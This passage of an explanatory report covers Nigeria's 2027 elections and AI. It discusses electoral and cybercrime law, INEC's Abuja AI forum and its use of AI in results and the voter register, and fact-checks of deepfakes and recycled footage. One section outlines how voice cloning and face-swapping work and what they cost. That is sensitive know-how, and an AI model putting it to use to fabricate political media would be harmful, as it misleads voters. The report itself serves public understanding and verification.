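The closest fit is section 127, which makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct, before or during an election, to hurt their chances or help a rival. A publisher who had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true has a defence. The maximum penalty is a fine of 200,000 naira, six months in prison or both.

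This could cover a recording like the one from 2023 in which Atiku and his allies seemed to plan to rig the election. A prosecutor would have to show that the recording amounted to a false statement about their conduct and that the accused had no good reason to believe it. Someone who forwarded the clip because he thought it was real might escape conviction, and rightly so. The disputed call between Obi and Bishop Oyedepo would be a harder case, even if someone proved it fake, because it appeared after the vote.

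Section 127 also covers false reports that a candidate has withdrawn. Under section 124, anyone who knowingly publishes a false result faces four years in prison, which could apply to a forged video of a returning officer. Section 132 sets a fine of 2 million naira or three years in prison for using a "fraudulent device or contrivance" to prevent people from voting, which might include a cloned voice that sends voters to the polls on the wrong day.

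More harmful offences don't obviously carry heavier penalties. Section 100 forbids anyone to circulate material for or against a candidate, true or false, on polling day or in the 24 hours before it. An individual who does so faces a fine of at least 3 million naira or six months in prison. The minimum fine for sharing an accurate campaign video the day before the election is 15 times the maximum fine for spreading a damaging lie about a candidate a month earlier.

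INEC's own lawyers, or lawyers it appoints, prosecute offences under the Electoral Act. They have to identify the person who made or published the fake, which is difficult when it first appears on an anonymous account. A conviction after the election also comes too late to correct what voters believed. These offences may deter an identifiable party official but are less likely to deter somebody abroad.

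#### The Cybercrimes Act and the Data Protection Act

The Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which the National Assembly amended in 2024, is a broader law that the police can use. Section 24 makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message online in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or pose a threat to life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 7 million naira. This section could cover a fake recording that called for attacks on a religious group, but it should not cover a fake that merely made a candidate look foolish. The Act also punishes computer-related forgery, which is creating inauthentic data with the intent that others treat it as genuine.

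Under the Data Protection Act, a candidate's face and voice can be personal data, so the candidate could complain that somebody had used them unlawfully to make a clone. A complaint might work against a company that offers voice cloning or a consultancy that works for a campaign, but it would do little about a clip that thousands of people had already forwarded.

#### Proposals for regulating AI

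A bill published by Nigeria's National Assembly would apply rules on electronic transactions, communications and records to "artificial intelligence agents", which could eventually affect how public bodies use AI. Nigeria's national AI strategy, as summarised by the OECD, envisages an ethics expert group and an independent governance body for AI, but it creates no offences. Neither the bill nor the strategy would give INEC a specific rule against synthetic campaign material.

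For now, several agencies share the work of dealing with false content. Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026) records a meeting that included the advertising regulator, the Ministry of Justice and the police's National Cybercrime Centre. Participants discussed obstacles including overlapping mandates, access to platform data and gaps specific to elections. Because a fake can spread within hours, uncertainty about which agency should act could matter as much as the wording of an offence.

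### The free-speech objection

Stronger enforcement is risky because the people who decide what is false may also be the people being criticized. Edetaen Ojo, executive director of Media Rights Agenda, warned regulators that measures against disinformation must not suppress free speech or justify arbitrary takedowns and internet shutdowns, according to Nigeria News Digest's *unesco regulators deliberate information integrity for 2027 polls*.

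Nigeria's experience with the Cybercrimes Act supports this concern. The original section 24 covered false messages that caused "annoyance" or "insult", which could describe much ordinary political speech. In 2022 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS found that the section violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to change it. A 2024 amendment removed those words.

About two months later, in May 2024, police arrested Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, accused him of violating the Cybercrimes Act, and held him for more than a week. The Committee to Protect Journalists linked the arrest to his report alleging corruption by a government official. Although the case did not involve deepfakes, it shows how police can use a law against false messages when somebody objects to a news report.

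Defenders of the law reasonably reply that a fabricated recording can provoke violence or keep people from voting, and that freedom of expression does not require a state to ignore that risk. Since the amendment, prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the message was false and meant to cause serious harm, so an honest mistake, a harsh opinion or an accurate report should not lead to a conviction.

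This answers the objection better for convictions than for arrests. A court may find that a reporter told the truth, but by then he may have spent a week in a cell, and other reporters will have noticed. In the last days of a campaign, an arrest alone can keep a story out of the news until after the vote.

The Electoral Act has a similar weakness. Besides results that the publisher knows to be false, section 124 covers any result "at variance with the signed certificate of return", the document that confirms the winner. The wording does not clearly require the publisher to know about the difference or have bad intent. Observers who published an honest count might therefore be at legal risk if INEC declared a different result, even though checking the official result is much of the reason for having observers.

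For most election fakes, section 127 looks like a safer basis for prosecution than the Cybercrimes Act because it deals specifically with false statements about candidates and protects people who had reasonable grounds for what they published. INEC can also respond to a forged announcement without prosecuting anyone, by quickly publishing the correct information and the evidence for it. This leaves critics free to speak, but it works only if voters believe the commission.

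## The Abuja forum of 14 to 16 October 2026

Before the forum, Amupitan addressed voters' trust in INEC in a speech to communication scholars in Abuja, which National Commissioner Sani Adam read on his behalf. He conceded that the 2023 election had made the commission's technology a source of doubt. According to News Central, he said such technology earns legitimacy only if it works reliably, people understand it and officials explain its failures honestly.

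He also warned that generative AI had made fake audio, video and images cheaper to produce and harder to identify. He said fabricated political material had already appeared in recent elections in West and East Africa, and that a fake could reach millions of people before anyone had shown it was false. He was also worried about microtargeting, in which software picks different political messages for different small groups of voters. A party could promise farmers higher food prices and city traders lower ones without either group seeing the other's advertisement. A deepfake detector would not help, because microtargeting can mislead people without any fabricated material.

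Amupitan offered a five-point plan. INEC would plan its technology and its communication together, answer false claims within the same news cycle, and tell the public in advance about known weaknesses and safeguards. It would also work more closely with fact-checkers, scholars and platforms, and keep spending on media literacy. Critics soon tested the promise to disclose weaknesses, the most unusual of the five points.

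On 29 September the Obidient Movement, which supports Peter Obi, objected to INEC's plans to use AI in the election. Its coordinator, Yunusa Tanko, said the commission had not properly explained how the technology would work, and he asked what problem it would solve. He considered transparency, independence and accountability more pressing than technology, according to allAfrica's *Obidient Movement Queries INEC's Proposed Deployment of Ai for 2027 Elections* (2026). He also alleged that officials who had managed INEC's computer systems in 2023 still held critical posts, and he called for independent tests before INEC used any AI.

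A week later, at a press conference on 6 October, INEC announced that it would use AI in verifying results (Babalola, 2026, *INEC moves to use AI in election result verification*). Amupitan said there that INEC had already built automated AI auditing tools into the process, under a "five-pillar" governance framework with mandatory human oversight, according to NigerianEye's *Nigerians will decide outcome of 2027 elections not algorithms* (2026). The forum opened eight days later.

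### Organisers, funders and guests

Yiaga Africa organised the AI and Democracy Forum 2026 with INEC, the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) and the Dataphyte Foundation, a Nigerian group that works with data. Microsoft, Google and TikTok supported the forum, as did the Luminate and MacArthur foundations, the German development agency GIZ, and the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), an American non-profit that advises electoral commissions.

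The forum's theme was "Safeguarding the 2027 General Elections in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". Electoral commissions from Senegal, Kenya, Gambia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Togo sent representatives, and security agencies, civic groups, journalists and students also took part.

The forum probably lasted three days. On the opening day, Premium Times called it a two-day event, but later articles in Premium Times and Daily Trust, which draw on the outcome document, give the dates as 14 to 16 October. Participants issued that document on 20 October, according to Daily Trust's account on allAfrica.

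### Amupitan's keynote

Amupitan's central promise in his speech was that algorithms "must never" decide the vote, and he called for AI to remain "a servant of democracy, not its master". He still expected AI to shape what voters read and hear, how fast election materials travel, and how people try to disrupt the vote.

He spent much of the speech on logistics. Machine-learning software could use past traffic, weather forecasts, road conditions and security incidents to choose routes for the vehicles that carry election materials. It could also forecast how much non-sensitive material each area needs, track warehouse stock and spot shortages early. These are relatively safe uses of AI, since a bad route delays deliveries to a polling unit but does not remove a voter from the register or change a vote count, and staff can see the mistake when materials don't arrive.

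INEC had tested some of these systems in the five major elections and more than 16 by-elections held since Amupitan took office in October 2025. He said civil society groups and observers had reported earlier deliveries and voting. These reports are encouraging, but they don't show how much the software contributed. In an election for one governor, INEC can concentrate staff and vehicles in a single state, which it cannot do on 16 January.

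Several of the innovations he listed are ordinary digital services that, as described, do not require AI. INEC's nomination portal had handled more than 15,000 nominations from 22 parties. Nigerians could start registering online, and in the Osun governorship election some voters whose cards were lost or damaged could download a replacement.

The two remaining uses, screening uploaded result sheets for anomalies and searching the register for duplicates, are more sensitive. allAfrica quotes Amupitan as saying that AI speeds up the search for duplicates through "over 13 million records". That can't be the whole register, because he said in the same speech that there were more than 100 million registered voters. He may have misspoken, the reporter may have misheard him, or he may have meant only part of the register, such as recent applications.

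The more records the search compares, the more chances the software has to mistake two people for one. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so a full comparison of 100 million records involves about 59 times as many pairs as one of 13 million.

During a panel session, Amupitan added that INEC had already been using AI in elections, first in its card readers and then in the BVAS device, which uses it to recognise faces and fingerprints. Agbo (2026), in *2027 election results will be decided by Nigerians, not algorithms*, also reported that he said cybersecurity concerns kept INEC from disclosing some of its preparations.

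Finally, he said INEC was completing a governance framework for AI with help from IFES. Its principles would include integrity, transparency, human intervention and public auditing. This is hard to reconcile with his statement at the 6 October press conference that the auditing tools were already working under a framework. INEC may have agreed the five pillars in outline but still have been writing the detailed rules, in which case it put the tools into its result process before it finished the rules for them.

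### Itodo's warning about opaque platforms

Samson Itodo of Yiaga Africa called rebuilding public confidence one of the major challenges before the elections and warned against opaque AI platforms for results, according to the Premium Times report on allAfrica.

His warning concerns withheld results rather than false ones. If software holds a sheet back from IReV for inspection, people outside INEC can see that it is missing but not whether the photograph was blurred, the sums were wrong, the network failed or somebody wanted time to change the figures. Nigerians were in that position on election night in 2023, and an AI check could revive their suspicions even if it works as INEC intends.

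### What participants warned of and asked for

In the outcome document, participants named electoral announcements made with AI, fabricated political content and targeted manipulation as threats to voters. They also warned of the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine evidence by claiming it is fake.

They also saw benefits in using AI for logistics, voter information, cybersecurity, access for people with disabilities, detecting duplicate registrations, and flagging unusual results. They worried most about errors in the last two uses.

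Most of the detailed recommendations went to INEC. Participants asked it to publish an election-specific AI framework naming each proposed use, its risks, data sources and safeguards, and vendors' duties. They also wanted independent audits before the election, stress tests of the upload system, transparent procurement, checks on vendors' claims about their products, and a public protocol for handling result sheets.

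These requests would fill several gaps in PETAD, such as the lack of a deadline for publishing audit findings. A list of AI uses and their risks would let a party or a newspaper ask about a particular tool, which is difficult while INEC speaks only of AI in general.

The most exact recommendation concerns alerts about duplicate voters or anomalous results. Daily Trust reports that participants wanted these alerts to lead to human investigation and not to automatic "deletion, rejection or suspension". Premium Times mentions only deletion and rejection. Including suspension makes a practical difference because Amupitan had told the forum that algorithms could examine sheets before INEC's results system accepted them. If a flagged sheet has to wait for an official to review it, the software has already suspended it, even if the official approves it an hour later. To follow Daily Trust's version,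 INEC would have to let the sheet through while an official checked it, perhaps with a visible note saying so.

The document also contained requests to technology companies, political parties and newsrooms, and a commitment by Microsoft about images of candidates. For Africa as a whole, participants called for "homegrown innovation" and local technical skills instead of "passive dependence on external vendors", although the forum's supporters included three large foreign technology companies.

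### INEC as partner and addressee

INEC helped to hold the forum, and participants then recommended actions for INEC to take. Newspapers reported that the commission and others were seeking safeguards, although many of these were INEC's responsibility to provide. The companies were in a similar position. IFES supported the forum while helping INEC to write the framework that participants wanted to see.

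This arrangement had advantages. Amupitan attended, made public commitments and answered questions on a panel. An organisation that works with INEC can remind its officials of what they promised. The participants' text also went beyond praise for the commission, with calls for outside audits, stress tests and open procurement, and Itodo warned about opaque platforms.

The commitments were weaker than the recommendations, however. According to allAfrica, INEC undertook to finalise its framework, adopt a binding principle of human oversight and defend its systems with AI-based cybersecurity. It also proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition. Participants had asked INEC to publish the framework, as well as recommending the independent audits and the results protocol, but none of these is among the reported commitments. Neither newspaper mentions a deadline for the commitments or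 a body to monitor them.

An organiser without ties to INEC might have pressed for dates, but it might not have persuaded the chairman to attend. Yiaga Africa observes elections, so it can still partly make up for the lack of dates by reporting in January which promises INEC kept.

### What INEC and ECOWAS had delivered by early December

The forum ended 92 days before the presidential election, so anything that needed training, testing or new contracts had to start almost at once. INEC planned to recruit about 700,000 temporary staff for the January vote alone. A rule for handling software alerts protects voters only if the people who handle the alerts know it, and some may have to apply it late at night after a full day's work.

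INEC was still finalising its governance framework in late October, according to Agbo. On 20 November Atiku Abubakar demanded that INEC publish the technical and operational framework for its results software. Five days later Amupitan's press secretary gave a speech about the commission's AI Division and its work on fabricated content, but the Premium Times account on allAfrica does not mention a finished governance framework. INEC may have had an internal text by then, but it had apparently not published one. If it published the framework in the first days of December, parties and observers had about six weeks to read it.

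Decisions that the framework should govern were already being made. The legal deadline for voter registration fell two days after the forum, and cleaning of the register continued through November. A framework that appeared in December could guide the results software in January, but it would come too late for much of the work on the register.

There is no clear sign that INEC had adopted a new binding principle on human oversight of AI. It already had an older principle in PETAD, which states that AI must not replace human decisions, and Amupitan had called oversight mandatory a week before the forum. The commitment would add little to PETAD unless INEC made it binding. INEC could do so through its election regulations, or through written instructions that forbid any official to remove a voter or hold back a result sheet because of an alert alone. The instructions would also have to say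 who decides and how quickly.

On cyber defence, Amupitan told the forum that INEC and outside experts look for faults and threats every day. But he spoke only of how AI could detect attacks, and it is unclear whether INEC had installed new systems by December. Secrecy makes more sense for cyber defence than for INEC's other work, because a detailed description of its defences would help an attacker. INEC could still let an independent firm test them and publish a short statement of who tested them, when, and whether the commission had fixed the serious faults.

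INEC's proposed coalition would bring together media organisations, editors, fact-checkers, civic groups and telecommunications operators. The operators could text corrections to people who do not use social media. But on 2 November Amupitan told a summit on electoral information that Nigeria "urgently requires" a structure for verifying evidence and responding to incidents together, as allAfrica's *Jega Warns Against Unchecked Use of Ai* (2026) reported, so the coalition was probably not operating then. On 25 November INEC spoke only of closer collaboration with media, fact-checkers and civic groups.

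The list of members also changed between the forum and the summit. In November Amupitan included security bodies and platform operators. Platforms are an obvious addition because they can remove or label fakes. Including security bodies is more delicate because, although they may know about a threat of violence before anyone else, fact-checkers who work alongside the police will find it harder to persuade opposition supporters that they are independent. Amupitan said that the structure should respect rights. It would help if INEC published the rules for who decides that something is false, and kept the police out of that decision.

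ECOWAS and its network of electoral commissions undertook to finalise unified West African guidelines for the responsible use of AI in elections. There was no clear sign of a final text by early December. The guidelines could help smaller commissions that lack the staff to write their own, and they might give INEC's critics a neutral standard to cite. They matter much less for January, because INEC would still have to turn them into instructions for its own officials.

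Three months was too short for some of what participants wanted. An outside audit team would need access to the systems and time to test them, and INEC would then need time to fix any problems the team found. Vendors would also resist new duties once they had signed their contracts. Publishing a list of AI tools and the official responsible for each would take much less time. The delay over the framework is therefore harder to excuse than an incomplete audit would be, particularly as INEC had created its AI Division almost a year and a half before the forum.

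### The argument over INEC's own AI

The forum did not settle the dispute that the Obidient Movement had opened in September. On 15 October, during the forum, Premium Times published a former INEC commissioner's warning that the commission should publish clear rules before using AI in sensitive work such as managing results (Eboesomi, 2026, *Ex-INEC commissioner raises concerns over AI use in results management*). This request was much the same as the forum's, with the important addition that the rules should come first.

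The activist Aisha Yesufu went further on the same day and called INEC itself the threat to the election. According to NigerianEye's *INEC Could “Ruin” 2027 Elections with AI* (2026), she objected to what she described as a plan to use AI to collate results. That overstates the plan Amupitan had described, in which software examines result sheets while people carry out the legal steps. But INEC made the mistake easy by announcing the tools before it had published the rules for them.

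Two weeks later, the group BBDYI asked for transparency in the use of AI during elections and for protection of women in politics against digital threats (Adelagun, 2026, *Group raises ethical considerations for INEC regarding the use of AI*).

Attahiru Jega, a former chairman of INEC, took a milder position at the summit on 2 November. He saw great potential in AI but warned that people could also use it to undermine elections, and he wanted safeguards and a framework for rapid response. He recommended that electoral commissions offer chatbots that answer from verified official data, and suggested that INEC look into this if it had not already. INEC is piloting such a chatbot, AskINEC, but Jega may not have known about it, in which case most voters probably did not either.

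Amupitan defended AI at the same summit. allAfrica's *INEC Chairman Says Ai Can Strengthen Democracy, Warns Against Election Disinformation* (2026) reports him as saying that AI "is not an enemy of democracy" and that commissions around the world were using it to run elections more efficiently. His defence answers people who reject AI altogether, but most of INEC's critics had asked what the software does and who can overrule it.

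By then INEC was also explaining the suspected AI-generated photographs found in its preliminary register in Etsako West, a local government area in Edo State. Lawrence Bayode, INEC's director of ICT, reportedly linked some of the images to alleged misconduct by registration officers who had access to the system. The commission said it would clean and correct the register before certifying it. If Bayode is right, the case supports Tanko's argument that the larger problem is accountability, since better software might have caught the pictures but would not have stopped officials with access from trying to add them.

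#### Atiku's letter

Atiku made the most detailed challenge in a letter to Amupitan, which his campaign made public on 20 November. He asked what causes the software to flag a result sheet, who set the threshold, who can change it and what happens to the sheet afterwards. According to allAfrica's *INEC Must Open Its AI System to Independent Audit Before Touching Results* (2026), he said a machine might fail to read a valid sheet because of poor light in the photograph, unfamiliar handwriting or worn paper. He also feared that INEC might treat an error as harmless in one area and as a reason for delay in another.

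Atiku asked INEC to name the developers and vendors and disclose the sources of the training data. He wanted independent security experts, party representatives and civic technologists to be able to inspect the source code, training data and decision logs. For every flagged sheet, he said, INEC should explain who reviews it, how the parties are informed and how they can object. He also said the software should not be able to delete, alter or permanently block a result, and asked INEC to confirm publicly that the signed Form EC8A keeps its legal status. He called for a live dashboard for the parties on election day and urged the National Assembly to summon INEC's leadership.

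He set a deadline of 28 November, the date of INEC's national rehearsal. That left eight days, too few for a serious audit of source code, training data and logs. A candidate who lost in court in 2023 also has an interest in recording his objections early, since they will be useful if he loses again. Neither point invalidates his questions. An official could answer the ones about thresholds and reviewers in a few pages, and INEC would need those answers anyway to train its staff.

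INEC's public answers up to then had been general. It had promised human oversight and said that security prevented it from disclosing some details. The security argument has some force against Atiku's demand for the code and exact thresholds, because a forger who knew them could design a false sheet to pass. But security is a very weak reason to withhold the procedure for reviewing flagged sheets, since publishing it would show party agents where to complain without helping a forger. To address concerns about unequal treatment, INEC could publish after the election how many sheets the software flagged in each state and how long officials took to clear them.

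Whether to give the parties live access is harder to decide. They could notice if the software was holding back results from one region, but they could also take an ordinary backlog and within minutes present it as proof of rigging. INEC could reduce that risk by showing everyone the same basic information on the public portal, for instance that a sheet has arrived and an official is reviewing it.

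On 3 December Atiku demanded another independent audit after INEC removed 2.4 million records from the voter register as invalid (Ezekiel Obi, 2026, *Atiku demands independent audit after INEC removes 2.4 million invalid voter records*). INEC has good reason to remove duplicates and dead voters, and a large number of removals is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. But the total does not show how many removals began with a software alert, or how often an official reviewed an alert and kept the voter on the register. INEC could publish both figures without disclosing anything about its security.

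## Fabricated audio, video and images in the 2027 campaign

Nigerians had heard a fake recording of their president before the participants in Abuja warned about fabricated political content. There is less evidence of the other two threats to voters that the participants named. False announcements in INEC's name appeared several times in 2026, but making them did not require AI. Most of the evidence for organised campaigns comes from officials who say they are the victims. Fact-checkers also spent much of the year on genuine videos with false captions.

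### How software copies a voice or a face

A voice-cloning system learns how written words turn into sound from recordings of many speakers. From a sample of another person's speech, it computes a numerical description of that voice, including its pitch and accent. The user then types text, and the system generates it as speech in that voice. Other systems change the voice in an actor's recording but keep the actor's timing and emotion. Politicians have hours of clean speech online. A few seconds can be enough for a recognisable copy, and a few minutes usually produce a better one.

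Cloning differs from splicing, in which an editor cuts up real speech and rearranges it. Analysts found that the 2023 Atiku recording consisted of pieces of his earlier speeches, according to Dubawa's 2025 investigation *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*. Dubawa is the fact-checking project of CJID, one of the forum's organisers.

Face-swapping software replaces a person's face in every frame of a video with somebody else's, keeping the original head movements and expression. A single good photograph of the new face may be enough. Lip-syncing keeps real footage of the speaker and redraws only the mouth to match new audio. A fully generated video needs no footage. The model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into frames that match a written description or continue a supplied photograph. These clips tend to be short, and small details such as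 the lettering on signs often come out wrong.

Voice cloning costs a few dollars a month, and free versions run on a good home computer. A short generated video usually costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Babatunde (2026) points out in *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media* that Nigeria has had propaganda for decades. AI makes convincing material cheaper to produce and lets it spread further. Checking that material has not become cheaper to the same degree, because it still takes up much of a journalist's day.

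### The president's voice notes

On 27 May 2026 a TikTok account called RATEL TV was circulating a video of Martins Otse, an activist known as VeryDarkMan, in which he appeared to be playing three leaked WhatsApp voice notes from President Tinubu. In them, a speaker who sounds like the president boasts that he will win whatever happens and complains that Peter Obi refused to step down for him. He also threatens to make insecurity worse in the South-East and says that ending the violence would deprive his party of its election funds.

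Two days later the TikTok post had only 211 likes and 25 shares, according to Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026). But by then copies were on Facebook and X, and someone had sent Dubawa another version on WhatsApp to ask whether it was real.

Dubawa found the original video on Otse's Instagram account, dated 26 May. In it, Otse answers a woman who had accused him of using charms, then plays an old campaign clip in which Tinubu tells voters not to re-elect him if he fails to provide electricity. Somebody had kept the opening of Otse's video and replaced the campaign clip with the voice notes. FactCheckHub, the fact-checking desk of the International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR) in Abuja, reached the same conclusion.

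This proves that Otse's video had been altered, but not that the voice was artificial, because an editor could have inserted a genuine leak. To check the voice, Dubawa compared the voice notes with two recent speeches by Tinubu. The speech in the notes was fast and smooth, with no audible breaths, and one sentence broke off mid-word before the pitch changed. Dubawa then ran each note through a detector from the company Hiya, which gave authenticity scores of 45, 2 and 48 out of 100. The two real speeches scored 97 and 77.

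The comparison with real speeches was a sensible precaution, since a detector that flagged every recording of Tinubu as fake would be useless here. Still, only one of the three scores strongly indicates a fake. A second tool labelled the audio a "potential deepfake", partly because of "unnatural pauses", although Dubawa's own listeners had noticed an absence of pauses. The verdict is very probably right, but it depends on several moderately good clues and the presidency's denial rather than on any one conclusive test.

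President Tinubu's spokesman, Bayo Onanuga, correctly said the audio was fake but wrongly accused Otse of spreading it, and called for him to face "the weight of the law". Otse's lawyers replied that a look at his verified accounts would have shown that he had neither made nor shared it, according to ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’*.

On 4 June Onanuga announced that police had arrested another man in Benin City, Edo State, and accused him of creating the voice, according to TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026). TVC News reported that a technology expert had traced the audio from X to Facebook and then to TikTok. Such tracing can find the earliest public copy, but if the audio first circulated on WhatsApp, someone other than the person who posted that copy may have made it. TVC News also repeated the claim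 that Otse had shared the audio, after the fact-checks had been published.

### Armoured vehicles at INEC's headquarters

A ten-second video showed soldiers on an armoured vehicle with two turrets driving past a sign for INEC's headquarters in Abuja. It appeared during a leadership dispute in the African Democratic Congress (ADC), when INEC had refused to recognise either faction and people expected a protest. One Facebook post said Tinubu had sent tanks to INEC but none to protect the people of Jos, a city in central Nigeria. The post got more than 6,800 likes, and a post on X got over 2,000 likes and 560 reposts.

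In a viral video of an armoured vehicle at INEC's headquarters, FactCheckHub found that the wheels moved independently of the vehicle and a sign hung in the air. It also compared the scene with the real headquarters and found that the entrance was the wrong colour and the sign read "Maitama Crescent", although INEC's address is Zambezi Crescent, in the Maitama district. According to ICIR's *Viral video of armoured vehicle at INEC headquarters is AI-generated*, the video's creator apparently started from an earlier picture of the security deployment.

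Soldiers and armoured personnel carriers did surround the building that Thursday, and several news outlets published photographs. A viewer who believed the clip was therefore right that soldiers had been deployed but wrong about the hardware, which is presumably why FactCheckHub rated the claim "misleading" rather than false. Fakes of this kind are awkward to correct because a flat denial would itself mislead people, and those who saw the real soldiers would have good reason to distrust it.

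Comparing the video with the actual street will stay useful for longer than looking for mistakes in wheels and signs. Video generators make fewer of those mistakes every year, but a forger who has never been to INEC's office can still get details such as the gate wrong.

### Announcements INEC never made

INEC denied at least three false announcements in the first seven months of 2026. On 2 January it rejected reports of a timetable for the general election, explaining in *NO TIME TABLE RELEASED YET FOR 2027 GENERAL ELECTION* (2026) that it had not yet published one. In March it disowned a graphic about a deadline for ministers and others to resign, which Legit.ng covered in *Did INEC Give Minister Adelabu, Others Deadline to Resign?*.

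The third fake, in July, was the most skilful. News Central's *INEC Dismisses Reports of Revised 2027 Campaign Timetable* (2026) describes a graphic that gave the correct polling dates but moved the end of campaigning for state assemblies from 4 to 5 February. A candidate who relied on this one-day change could have broken the Electoral Act's ban on campaign material just before a vote.

All three cases were easy to verify because INEC sets the election calendar. A reporter could ask the chairman's press secretary or, after February, check the published timetable. None of the denials mentions AI. Anyone with INEC's logo and an image editor could have made the graphics, so a rule that applied only to AI-made announcements would not have covered them.

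INEC did suspect AI in another forgery. On 10 April, screenshots on X seemed to show Amupitan cheering Tinubu's victory in 2023 with the reply "Victory is sure". INEC's investigators pointed out that the reply was timestamped 13 minutes before the post it answered. According to CityPost (2026), the commission considered this proof of manipulation and said somebody had probably used AI to create or alter the posts.

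The impossible time is strong evidence that the reply is fake, but it doesn't show that AI was used, because people have long faked screenshots with ordinary software. INEC dated the account's creation to September 2022, according to Telegraph.ng's *Forensic probe shows Amupitan’s alleged X account fake*, but Peoples Gazette's *INEC chairman Amupitan disowns post backing Tinubu in 2023, says tweet fabricated* (2026) reported that the newspaper's own check dated it to April. This discrepancy remains unexplained, though publishing the full forensic report might resolve it.

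### Cases that only interested parties have judged

Denials are much less informative when they come from the person in the video. In January 2026 a clip showed Florence Ajimobi, a former first lady of Oyo State, apparently saying that the ruling All Progressives Congress (APC) would treat the state's governorship election as a war and use money and federal power to win it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Florence Ajimobi denies viral 2027 election video, says it’s AI-generated* quotes a statement from her office denying that she made the remarks. She may well be telling the truth, but her denial is no stronger evidence than Obi's was in 2023, and an outside examination of the clip would be more informative.

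The armed forces and the police have also judged whether videos of themselves are real. In June the Defence Headquarters said a video of the chief of defence staff and the army chief was a deepfake, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* (2026). Later that month, police in the capital territory dismissed a viral video of Obi addressing officers as edited footage from 2024, when police went to the Labour Party's headquarters during a leadership dispute, according to allAfrica's *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation* (2026). At least in the Obi case, others can check the claim by comparing the video with recordings of the 2024 incident.

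On 15 November, the presidential media aide Dada Olusegun posted a picture on X showing an enormous crowd at Tinubu's rally in Plateau State the day before. Users replied with videos of empty seats at the venue and accused him of using AI. Olusegun could not be reached, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026). NigerianEye's *Presidency Allegedly Deletes Tinubu's Jos Rally Photo After AI Manipulation Claims* (2026) then reported that the presidency had apparently taken the picture down. Idakwo's *Atiku Lampoons Tinubu Over Alleged AI Enhanced Rally Photo* (2026) described how Atiku mocked his rival over the picture.

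No fact-checker seems to have published a verdict on the picture. Its removal looks suspicious, but empty seats in one part of a stadium at one moment don't prove that the stadium was never full. The original file, or other photographs from the same angle, would be better evidence.

Two weeks later the accusation went the other way, when Ibrahim Kabir Masari, Tinubu's adviser on political matters, told the broadcaster DCL Hausa that viral videos of crowds chanting against the president were AI fabrications, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). If the crowds were real, his claim is an example of the liar's dividend. A video of a crowd is easier to deny than a video of a speech, because no individual in the crowd has a reputation to defend or an obvious reason to come forward.

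### Real footage with a false caption

From August 2026, Facebook users shared a video of Ned Nwoko, a senator from Delta State, trying to address a crowd that drowned him out with chants for Obi. The caption said he was campaigning for Atiku in the town of Agbor. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation based in Johannesburg, linked to about 15 posts with the video.

Its researcher ran still frames from the video through Google's reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found posts from 21 and 22 February 2023, days before the last presidential election. The party affiliations in the video were also out of date. Nwoko chants the name of the PDP, but he left that party in January 2025 and later joined Tinubu's, while Atiku is now the ADC's candidate. The deception required only a Facebook account, and the check, republished as allAfrica's *Old Video of Nigerian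 Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning* (2026), exposed it without a deepfake detector.

Other Africa Check articles from the same months describe similar cases. allAfrica's *Old Video Used to Falsely Claim Supporters of Nigerian Presidential Hopeful Peter* (2026) describes a 2022 march that users presented as a new "one million walk" for Obi in Calabar. The former official in allAfrica's *Interview With Former Vice Chair of Nigeria's Ruling APC* (2026) did say that his old party could win only by rigging, but he said it in 2024. Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) reports that in November users passed off a concert by supporters of Oyo's governor as an Atiku rally, adding campaign graphics to make it convincing.

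Two more fact-checks concern fabricated pictures. Ewuji (2026), in *Doctored Image Falsely Shows Nigerian President Bola Tinubu*, examined a picture that appeared to show Tinubu at the United Nations in September and found that his deputy had gone instead. The other picture imitated the front page of a newspaper called "The Daily Tribune" and promised petrol at 200 naira a litre if Tinubu won again. Petrol now costs more than 1,000 naira a litre, after he ended the subsidy, so the promise would matter to almost every household. allAfrica's *Fabricated Newspaper Front Page Falsely Claims Nigerian President Bola Tinubu Promised Petrol* (2026) reports that Africa Check found no sign of the newspaper or the promise. AI or an ordinary image editor could have produced either picture.

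Four of these six checks involved genuine footage, and none of the six depended on showing that someone had used AI. The six articles are a selection and may not be representative, but Africa Check's regular mid-year lists of verdicts give the same impression. One list includes old videos passed off as scenes from the school kidnappings in Oyo State, and another includes an invented endorsement of Obi by the businessman Aliko Dangote.

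None of the main fact-checkers appears to have published the share of its 2026 election checks that concerned AI-made material. allAfrica reported that Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at Dubawa, told Deutsche Welle that AI-driven disinformation was "becoming commonplace". She mentioned parties that inflate their crowds but gave no figures. Even a good count would be biased, because fact-checkers can disprove an old video in minutes but may never resolve an anonymous voice note. A low share of AI cases among published verdicts could therefore mean that such fakes are rare or that they are hard to check.

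Fact-checkers have a routine for suspected AI material. For Dubawa's *Six AI-generated deepfakes that deceived Nigerians in 2025*, journalists examined a clip in which a cleric named Gumi seemed to ask for bandits' welfare to be included in the budget. They noticed odd body movements and a voice unlike his own, ran the clip through two detectors, and searched for any credible news report of the remark. The search is useful because when a famous man says something outrageous in public, somebody else usually records it. It is of little use for a supposedly private call or voice note, which nobody else would have recorded.

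### WhatsApp, voice notes and Nigerian languages

Bloomwit Africa, a communications consultancy, puts the share of Nigerian internet users on WhatsApp at 96.5%, according to *Nigeria's First 'Deepfake Election'* (2026). Dubawa's investigation a year earlier put it at 95%. Both figures leave out Nigerians who are not online, and neither measures how many fakes people receive on the app.

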